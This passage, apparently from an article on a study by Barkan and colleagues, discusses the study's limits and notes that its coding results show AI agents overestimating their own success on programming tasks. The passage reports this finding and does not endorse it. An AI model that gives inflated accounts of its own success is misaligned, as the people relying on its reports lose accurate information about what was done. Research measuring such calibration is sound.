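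The questions were short, so the results may not apply to work that takes an agent hours. Barkan and colleagues did not measure people on their programming tasks because it would have cost far more. The coding results can therefore show that agents overestimate their success, but not whether programmers would predict their own any better on the same tasks.
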